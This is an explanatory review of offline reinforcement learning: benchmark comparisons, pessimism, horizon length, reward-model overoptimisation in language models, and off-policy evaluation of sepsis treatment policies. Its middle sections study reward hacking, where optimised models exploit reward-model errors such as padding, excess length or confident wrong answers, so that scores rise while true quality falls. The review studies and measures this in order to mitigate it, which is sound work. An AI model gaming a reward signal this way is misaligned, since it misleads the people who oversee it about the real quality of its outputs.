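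CQL's advantage in Atari games also grew when there was less data. Trained on 1% of a DQN agent's history, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, against 384 for QR-DQN, which has no offline correction. With 10% of the history, CQL scored 13,856 in Q*bert and QR-DQN scored 7,091, but in Seaquest and Asterix CQL did worse than at least one of the two uncorrected methods tested.

Later papers report higher scores on D4RL, but the scores are hard to compare. Oh and Lee give IQL a score of 28 on one large maze dataset, while Zhang and colleagues give it 48. Different settings or dataset versions may explain this 20-point difference, but it is larger than many of the gains reported for new methods. Zhang and colleagues also write that their method improves on TD3+BC by 14.5% on two robot-hand datasets, but their table shows the total rising from 9.9 to 124.6. The 14.5% figure matches the gain over IQL.

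A more basic problem, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that many researchers choose a method's settings by trying the resulting policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The number of trials varies between papers, and few papers report it.

To make the trials visible, Jackson and colleagues re-evaluated ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets as follows:

1. For each algorithm, fix one range of settings for all datasets and train 20 policies with settings drawn from it.
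2. Pick eight of the policies at random and let a selection program test them, one episode at a time.
3. After each test, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
4. Repeat the selection 500 times and average the results.

This gives a score for every number of trials. No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, ranked first on five of the nine datasets for at least some number of trials, and IQL on four. On the datasets without walking or running robots, the three methods that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat plain imitation. Their developers had originally tested them only on simulated robots of that kind. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of a later system that combines parts of the other methods because they judged that its performance did not justify its complexity.

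The disagreement penalty may not be the main reason the model-based methods did poorly. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's models but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six datasets.

The selection step was also subject to the optimizer's curse. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had mediocre average returns but occasional excellent episodes. While the program was testing each policy for the first time, every additional test made it more likely to pick one of these policies, so performance temporarily fell.

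### What caution costs

All these methods have at least one setting that controls how cautious they are, and the dosing example shows why the records alone may not be enough to find the right value. Oh and Lee found that less varied data call for more noise, as expert data did best with a lot of noise and random data with little. This gives a hospital some guidance, but they describe choosing the noise level without prior information about the dataset as an unsolved problem.

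The gains from the noise penalty are also smallest where the data are poorest. Across 18 robot datasets, TD3 with the penalty averaged 82, compared with 70 for TD3+BC. On the three datasets with random data, the scores went from 31 to 30, from 9 to 10 and from 2 to 6. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on seven tasks that imitate real applications, with complications such as time delays. It beat TD3+BC on six of them, but its total score was only 3.8% higher, and two-thirds of that gain came from a single task.

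A cautious policy may also be a poor starting point for further learning. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) trained policies offline, then continued training them online with SAC. In several tasks, policies from CQL, IQL and TD3+BC got worse as soon as online learning began. In two tasks, this happened even when the offline dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy.

To investigate the drop, de Lara and Shkurti mixed each policy's weights from before and after online training in different proportions. In the tasks with a drop, the mixtures often performed worse than either set of weights alone, as if a valley separated two hills. Training doesn't follow a straight line between the two sets of weights, so this evidence about the cause is only suggestive. Continuing with TD3+BC online avoided the drop but led to weaker final policies. Their method, SMAC, trains the critic so that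 its estimates rise in the directions where recorded actions become more common. It avoided the drop in all six tasks.

In a hospital, an early drop in performance would matter even if the policy later recovered, because patients would receive worse treatment in the meantime.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt the benchmark results. On many standard datasets, pessimistic methods learned good policies even when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or reversed its sign. A method that succeeded only by estimating values well should have failed, because it was trained on the wrong rewards.

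Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with how people collect data. Suppose every reward is zero, but the learner assigns a loss of 100 to leaving the recorded states. A policy that stays within the data forever has a value of 0, and one that leaves after k steps has a value of −100γ^k, so the learner selects a policy that stays. If most of the records show a robot moving upright, staying within the data means not falling over, and that alone can earn a good score.

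This works only if the data are biased in a helpful direction. A learner that stays close to records of harmful treatment will keep giving harmful treatment. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a pessimistic learner finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward in a given set, even if that set excludes the true reward.

A high benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of accurate values than it seems. Some of the score may come from avoiding unfamiliar states, which doesn't require knowing which recorded action is best. Training the same method with zero rewards provides a useful baseline, because any improvement over it must come from the reward information. Pessimism is no less useful given this result, which suggests that it often works by keeping the policy in familiar states over the long run, as well as by correcting the estimates of particular actions.

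### Is overestimation still what limits performance?

Researchers have usually blamed poor offline results on inaccurate values. Park and colleagues (2024) argue that policy extraction (turning the values into a policy) and how well the policy behaves in states missing from the data now matter more.

They first varied the method of learning values and the method of extracting a policy separately, along with the amount of data for each, in 15,488 training runs on eight tasks. DDPG+BC raises the critic's estimate directly while staying near the recorded actions, much as TD3+BC does. SARSA, the alternative to IQL here, estimates the value of the behaviour policy and takes no maximum. The table gives average scores for five of the tasks:

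| Task | IQL values, AWR | IQL values, DDPG+BC | SARSA values, AWR | SARSA values, DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploration data | 99 | 191 | 94 | 193 |
| Cheetah, exploration data | 71 | 101 | 78 | 131 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 56 | 61 |
| Large maze | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

On the walker task, changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing the value method made almost no difference. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The large maze, which has long routes and a reward only at the goal, is an exception. No extraction method could make up for SARSA's poor value estimates there.

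Part of AWR's weakness is that its weights are exponential. A record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 records with a weight of e², so a few records can dominate training. AWR can also only imitate what the records contain, so in the dosing example it could never choose a dose above 5.

To test the second claim, Park and colleagues let policies trained with IQL continue learning online in six tasks and measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the policy didn't improve in the recorded states, only in the states it reached itself. Its accuracy in those states was also the best predictor of its score. This fits the earlier evidence that policies drift into unfamiliar states, a problem that lowering the values of unfamiliar actions doesn't directly solve.

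All the study's value methods avoid evaluating unrecorded actions during training, and its extraction methods keep the policy near the data. The study therefore measures what goes wrong with those protections in place, and it doesn't show that overestimation has stopped being dangerous. SAC's scores on expert data show what can happen without the protections.

A year later, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, proposed another limit, the number of steps between an action and its result. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four hard robot tasks, about 1,000 times the size of a typical dataset. Imitation and three standard offline methods, including IQL, could not solve all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at moving eight cubes into place. Making the network 35 times larger improved results somewhat on some tasks, but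 not enough to master them.

To isolate the cause, they built a simple problem in which a row of states works like a combination lock. The right one of two actions moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose target adds up n recorded rewards before using an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × max Q(sₙ, a)

With n = 64, it takes 64 rounds of bootstrapping to carry information from the end of a 4,096-step lock to the start. Without discounting, if every round added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the first value would be off by 6.4, compared with about 410 for one-step bootstrapping. In the experiment, both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster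 as the lock got longer.

On the robot tasks, longer targets often helped a great deal, and so did splitting the policy into one part that picks a subgoal and another that reaches it. SHARSA, which does both, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master all of them even with a billion steps.

This evidence is strong for the tasks tested, but it doesn't show whether long horizons or overestimation is the bigger problem in general. Park and colleagues deliberately removed thin coverage and distributional shift, the conditions under which rarely tried actions cause the most trouble. The two explanations also overlap, because long horizons do harm by letting errors build up in the targets, and maximisation bias is one source of those errors. The experiment measured how far the values were from the truth, but didn't separate maximisation bias from other errors.

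Nidadala and Guthi (2026) reply in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can hide the best policy, however much data there is. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point at every step, but taking it even once brings a penalty at the end. Suppose there are ten steps and the penalty is 100. A learner that counts only the rewards from those steps will choose the greedy action every time and finish with −90, when it could have finished with 0 by never choosing it.

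Nidadala and Guthi present this as a complement to Park and colleagues' findings, but it applies only partly to the methods Park and colleagues use. The n-step target ends with an estimate of the value of everything after step n, so a later penalty can still affect the estimates for earlier states if the state records whether the learner has taken the greedy action. A more direct weakness, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that their methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. If doctors give the right treatment on Monday and the wrong ones on Tuesday and Wednesday, a three-step target undervalues Monday's treatment because it includes the effects of the later mistakes.

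## Does the same error arise when a language model is optimised against a reward model?

Thin coverage and inflated estimates are still problems when the decision is a single response from a language model, but long horizons are not. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The original model is the behaviour policy, because it wrote the responses that people judged. The value estimate is the score from a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgements.

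A reward model is usually trained on comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that they prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)), so a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. The finished reward model will then score any text, including text unlike anything people compared.

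The analogy with hospital records is imperfect in two ways. A developer can calculate exactly how likely the original model is to give a response, whereas nobody recorded how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the judged responses often come from a different model, so the original model's probabilities are only a rough guide to which responses the reward model was trained on.

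### Keeping the best of N

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no further training, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that it can worsen the faults of a bad reward model.

Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 20% of the time. The reward model rightly gives correct answers a score of 1 and ordinary wrong answers a score of 0. But one response in 1,000 is a long, confident wrong answer that scores 2. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if its N samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

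| N | Chance of a correct answer | Average score of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.90 |
| 24 | 97% | 1.02 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 2.00 |

The score keeps rising as N increases, but the chance of a correct answer peaks at N = 24 and then falls sharply. A test on a few hundred typical responses could easily miss the fault, but a search through thousands almost always finds it.

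### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

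They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of ln(new probability ÷ original probability). For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-N: d × (α − βd)
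- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

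If the score were true quality plus independent normal noise, the expected quality at a given score would follow the same shrinkage formula that corrects the optimizer's curse, so it would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

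New human judgements of the optimised model's responses should reduce this error, much as acting does for an online learner. If a developer retrains the reward model k times during optimisation, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of βd ln k. This calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

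How much optimisation a reward model can withstand also depends on how many comparisons it learned from. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the best attainable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The part about M uses the earlier bound on the largest of n normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about any others, so nobody can do better than pick the best of those 2M.

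In their experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The theory also assumes that judging one response gives no information about the quality of another, although reward models are useful only because they generalise.

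### Coverage and reward-model error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, brought the theory of offline reinforcement learning to this problem. For a given prompt, their results depend on two quantities:

- ε² is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the original model.
- C measures how well the original model covers a good policy. It is the average, over the good policy's responses, of the good policy's probability divided by the original model's.

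In the maths example, ε² is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. A policy that gives only correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so C is 5. Jiang and Xie's coverage ratio is the largest of these ratios instead of the average, but here they are all equal.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret much below √(C × ε²), however many responses it draws. For best-of-N, leaving out logarithms and constants, they prove that regret is at most

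C/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was. Rare responses on which the reward model is badly wrong can therefore count up to N times as much as they did in the average ε². At the best N, the guarantee is of order ε^(2/3) for fixed C, and the paper gives problems in which best-of-N can do no better. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times the limit that applies to every method.

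Best-of-N has a single setting for two jobs, since N determines both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate them with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy with the highest

average score − β × chi-squared divergence from the original model

The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, with C calculated for the policy itself, so the penalty is directly on poor coverage. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by a weight:

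weight = (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ

The number λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Since λ is unknown and nobody can list every response, the method works by sampling:

1. Draw N responses and find the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. Go through a set of responses one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
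3. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one final draw.

In the maths example with β = 0.2, λ is about 0.01. The method always accepts an overrated answer, accepts a correct one half the time and never accepts an ordinary wrong one. Correct answers are 200 times as common as overrated ones, so the accepted answer is correct 99% of the time. The method needs about ten draws on average to accept an answer. Allowing more draws doesn't change the outcome, because the method usually stops long before it draws an overrated answer.

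With the right β, this method's guarantee matches the √(C × ε²) limit. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer won't know, but β doesn't need to be exact in the maths example, where any value from 0.03 to 0.2 gives a correct answer at least 96% of the time. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it started out better than the guarantee.

### Why a KL penalty restrains rare responses less

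Developers more often penalise KL divergence when they train a language model against a reward model. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. Suppose a policy puts half its probability on one response that the original model seldom gives:

| Original probability of the response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
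| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 125 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.2 | 125,000 |

Making the response a thousand times rarer roughly doubles the KL penalty but multiplies the chi-squared penalty by a thousand.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each original probability by exp(score/β), up to a constant, so every extra point of score multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the maths example, a factor large enough to suppress ordinary wrong answers also raises the odds of overrated answers relative to correct ones. The policy is most accurate when the factor is 28 (β of about 0.3). It is then correct 78% of the time, and its errors are split equally between ordinary wrong answers and overrated ones. Sampling from a KL-penalised policy in the same way can also take far more draws, of order exp(R/β) instead of R/β, where R is the highest possible score.

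In experiments with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

How badly a KL penalty can fail depends on how extreme the errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose one response in a trillion has a score of 1 million. Giving that response a probability of 0.1% raises the average score by 1,000 but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.02. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can instead lead to policies of arbitrarily high quality. The reward models Kwa and colleagues measured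 seemed to have light tails, which may be one reason why KL penalties have worked tolerably well.

### Chi-squared regularisation in practice

Huang and colleagues tested their method on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), and maths and chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark (MMLU). They generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and used four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy over the original model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192:

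| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, chi-squared | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The benefit is clearest on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than taking a single response. With LLAMA-RM, the two methods performed almost equally. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is around 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH.

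The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers picked its best β but tested best-of-N only at a single large N. They expected best-of-N with a well-chosen N to do nearly as well on these tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The maths example is consistent with this, since best-of-24 is correct 97% of the time. The experiments show that chi-squared regularisation protects against choosing too large an N, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

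### Does best-of-N look better when measured by win rate?

Adam Block, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, later questioned how much its criticism of best-of-N matters in practice. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace average reward with win rate, the chance that a response beats a fresh one from the original model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical responses. They argue that people supply only comparisons, so the size of a reward may mean very little.

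Measured by win rate, best-of-N with the right N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. Part of the reason is that the problems where best-of-N falls short in average reward involve rare, very valuable responses. A response worth 100 and a response worth 2 both beat one worth 1, so missing the first barely lowers the win rate.

Too large an N still does harm, because best-of-N can reach more misjudged responses as N grows. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the top-scoring 1/M of them. In the maths example, the top tenth of 10,000 responses would contain about 10 overrated answers and 990 correct ones, so a random pick is correct 99% of the time. This is simpler than the chi-squared method, though someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can have far higher regret in win rate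 than this one.

Win rate is a sensible measure for chat or creative writing, where nobody can say how many points a response is worth. It is less suitable when a few responses could do serious damage, because a disastrous response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared method penalises every departure from the original model, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual responses instead, which is closer to a lower confidence bound. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using typical responses from the original model. On unfamiliar text the predictions tend to be poor, so the squared prediction error serves as the margin:

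adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

Online learners have used the same kind of error as an exploration bonus, with the opposite sign.

The tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to 512 responses per prompt. The small network saw only GSM8K training problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

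| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large N, and the combination also beat the highest accuracy that best-of-N reached at any N. The paper describes the combination's accuracy as rising steadily with N, although the table shows a drop of 1.5 points at the end. The choice of features also mattered. When the small network had to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

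On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking response worked better. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's spurious preferences dominated its scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. Some of the penalty's success may come from formatting. In their example of an overrated response, the response gave a wrong answer and lacked the required final line, which familiar responses usually include.

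### Errors that more data do not remove

All these methods assume that the reward model is more trustworthy on common responses than on rare ones. This assumption is reasonable for random error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. It fails if the people making the comparisons consistently prefer worse responses.

Suppose half of a model's responses contain padding, which is worthless but which raters treat as worth 1 point. More comparisons would make the reward model's estimate of that 1 point more precise, but wouldn't correct it. A policy that always pads has a C of just 2, so the chi-squared penalty is only β/2, and a lower confidence bound would also favour padding. Huang and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help because ε² is 0.5, which makes √(C × ε²) 1 point, as much as the padding seems to be worth.

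Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this kind of error because they treated the gold model's labels as the truth. They name it as a separate source of overoptimisation, one that arises when raters choose responses that only appear to be what they want.

Eisenstein and colleagues found both kinds of error in real reward models. They trained 25 reward models, differing only in their random seeds, for each of three tasks and three model sizes. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on the responses of a language model optimised against one of them. Combining five reward models reduced overoptimisation, especially if their seeds differed from the start of training. One would expect this if part of the error is random.

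But all five could still share a bias. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimised for factual accuracy and too wordy when they optimised for quality. An assistant optimised for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when several models judged the answers during training. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but after an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the reward kept rising.

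Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. For normal errors and the best of 100 responses, the upper bound on the average overestimate falls from 3.0σ with one judge to 2.4σ with five and 2.1σ with infinitely many.

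Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have gained 3 points from each judge for its length. A penalty for disagreement would be zero in both cases.

Telling these cases apart takes an outside measure of quality, and one noisy measure isn't enough because its errors would look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An exact answer checker and a judge from outside the group are a more credible pair than two closely related language models, which may both reward padding.

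## How can a policy's promised value be checked before it is used?

Checking a learned policy requires evidence that wasn't used to choose it. The score used to select the policy can't confirm its value because of the optimizer's curse.

### Held-out data

Suppose a hospital compares ten treatments on 100 patients each, and every treatment has a true cure rate of 50%. The highest observed cure rate will average about 58%. If the hospital sets aside the records of another 100 patients per treatment and checks only those for the chosen treatment, the new estimate will average 50%. These records, called held-out data, remove the bias because they didn't affect which treatment was chosen, but they don't improve the choice itself.

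The bias returns when a team uses the held-out data to choose among policies. Suppose the team trains 100 equally good policies, tests them all on the same held-out patients and reports the best result. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the best result will be about 12.5 points too high.

Policies tested on the same patients usually have correlated errors, which reduces the excess. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, we can write each error as √ρ times a shared part plus √(1 − ρ) times an independent part. The shared part moves every estimate equally, so it can't affect which policy scores highest. The excess is therefore √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors. With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 12.5 points to about 6.3. The simplest way to remove the rest is to test the chosen policy on a separate set of records that nobody opens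 until the team has settled on that policy.

### Correcting the winner's interval

If the team has no records to spare, it can correct for the selection mathematically. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive estimates and confidence intervals for an option picked because it scored highest.

Suppose two treatments have estimated cure rates of 60% and 58%, each with a standard error of 5 points. Since the 60% treatment won, its estimate must have been above 58%. The corrected estimate is the true rate at which, among all results above 58%, half would be above 60%:

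P(estimate > 60) / P(estimate > 58) = ½

For independent normal errors, the solution is 52.7%. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead:

| Winner and runner-up | Corrected estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | 52.7% | 50% to 70% | 13% to 69% |
| 60% and 50% | 59.8% | 50% to 70% | 48% to 70% |

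When the lead is small, the corrected interval can be too wide to be useful. One can instead widen the intervals for all the options until, 95% of the time, every interval contains its option's true value. The winner's interval then contains its true value at least 95% of the time. The margin here would be 11 points for two treatments, 14 for ten and 17 for a hundred. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid interval, which adjusts to the winner's lead but is never much wider than the second kind.

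These corrections address only the bias from picking the option with the highest estimate. They assume that each estimate was unbiased before that choice, which is often false when the data come from someone else's decisions.

### Three ways to estimate a new policy's value

Hospital records, including those a team holds out, show what happened under the doctors' policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from data that another policy produced.

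Weighting extends inverse-propensity weighting to a series of decisions. For each decision in a patient's history, the analyst divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the doctors' probability of taking it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight, and the estimate is the average of weight × return. If the new policy always picks a single action in each state, one disagreement with the recorded actions makes the weight zero. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides the sum of weight × return by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. It is more stable but slightly biased. In the earlier case where two visitors saw advertisement B and both clicked, it gives a click rate of 100% instead of 200%.

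A fitted value model instead predicts the outcomes of the actions the new policy would take. Its estimates vary less, but they include any extrapolation error in the model.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For a single decision, it is the average over all patients of

predicted outcome of the policy's action + (actual − predicted outcome) ÷ propensity

where the second term counts only for patients who received that action. For patients of a given kind, a fraction equal to the true propensity received it, so the error of the estimate averages

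(predicted − true outcome) × (1 − true propensity ÷ assumed propensity)

The bias is zero if either the predictions or the propensities are right, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust. If the prediction is 10 points too high and the analyst assumes a propensity of 25% when it is really 20%, the estimate is only 2 points too high. But if doctors never took the action for such patients, the true propensity is zero, and the estimate is the full 10 points too high.

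### Outcomes that no sample contains

Suppose a hospital holds out the records of 1,000 patients, and its doctors always gave a certain drug to severe cases:

| Condition | Drug | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | No | 400 | 380 |
| Mild | Yes | 400 | 380 |
| Severe | Yes | 200 | 80 |
| Severe | No | 0 | unknown |

Under the doctors' policy, 84% survived. A new policy would give the drug to nobody. Its survival rate is 76% if every untreated severe patient dies and 96% if every one survives, and the records are consistent with anything in between. Each method nevertheless produces a single figure:

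- Weighted importance sampling gives 95%, because only the untreated mild patients match the policy.
- Plain weighting gives 76%, as if every untreated severe patient had died.
- A value model might learn from the mild cases that the drug makes no difference, and predict 84%. The doubly robust estimate is then also 84%, because no record can correct the prediction for severe patients.

If only 5% of untreated severe patients would survive, the policy's true survival rate is 77%, 7 points lower than the doctors'. Weighted importance sampling makes it look 11 points higher than the doctors'. Holding out a million patients treated by the same doctors would not correct this error.

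### Effective sample size

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) defines the effective sample size as the number of patient histories in which the doctors' decisions agree with the proposed policy. When the weights are unequal, statisticians often use (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) instead. By that formula, 25 patients with equal weights count as 25, but if one patient's weight is ten times each of the others, the 25 patients count as only about 9.

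The number of patients whose treatment matches the policy at every decision falls exponentially as decisions accumulate. If a policy agrees with doctors on 68% of decisions, it will agree on every one of 13 independent decisions for about one patient in 150.

In a 2018 study of sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned policy on 3,855 held-out patients, of whom an average of only 25 had non-zero weights. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The 2019 guidelines conclude that old records are more reliable for refining current practice than for discovering new treatments.

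A small effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but an estimate with a large one can still be wrong. In the example with the untreated severe cases, 400 patients matched the new policy, and the estimate was 18 points too high.

### The AI Clinician's predicted benefit

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). It uses 750 patient states, 25 dose combinations and rewards of ±100, as in the sepsis work described earlier. To keep the policy away from rare treatments, the researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the records.

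They chose and tested the policy as follows:

1. Learn a policy from a random 80% of the Boston records, and repeat this to get 500 candidates.
2. Estimate each candidate's value on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.
4. Test it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

The last step was a sound precaution, because the highest of 500 lower bounds is no longer a reliable lower bound. The paper reports that the best candidate's lower bound exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy once the researchers built enough models. But building more models would raise the highest bound even if all the policies were equally good.

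In the other hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On this scale, 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. Halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues write that researchers had tried for a decade or more to find new treatments that reduce these deaths, and had failed.

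Testing a policy on data from new hospitals protects against selection bias, but the estimate still depended on patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy. For the evaluation, the researchers let the policy take other actions 1% of the time so that no patient's weight would be zero. With that 1% split among 24 other actions, a single disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

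### Never treating anyone scores well

Gottesman and colleagues had published their warning a few months earlier, using the same Boston database and a similar model with 750 states. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team were co-authors, so the warning was partly self-criticism. Under one weighting method, a policy of never giving either drug appeared to beat every other policy tested, including the doctors'. Only patients who had received neither drug matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with, as in the example above.

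A doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but it included some of the value model's overestimation. The learned policy's possible advantage disappeared when the estimate used weighting alone.

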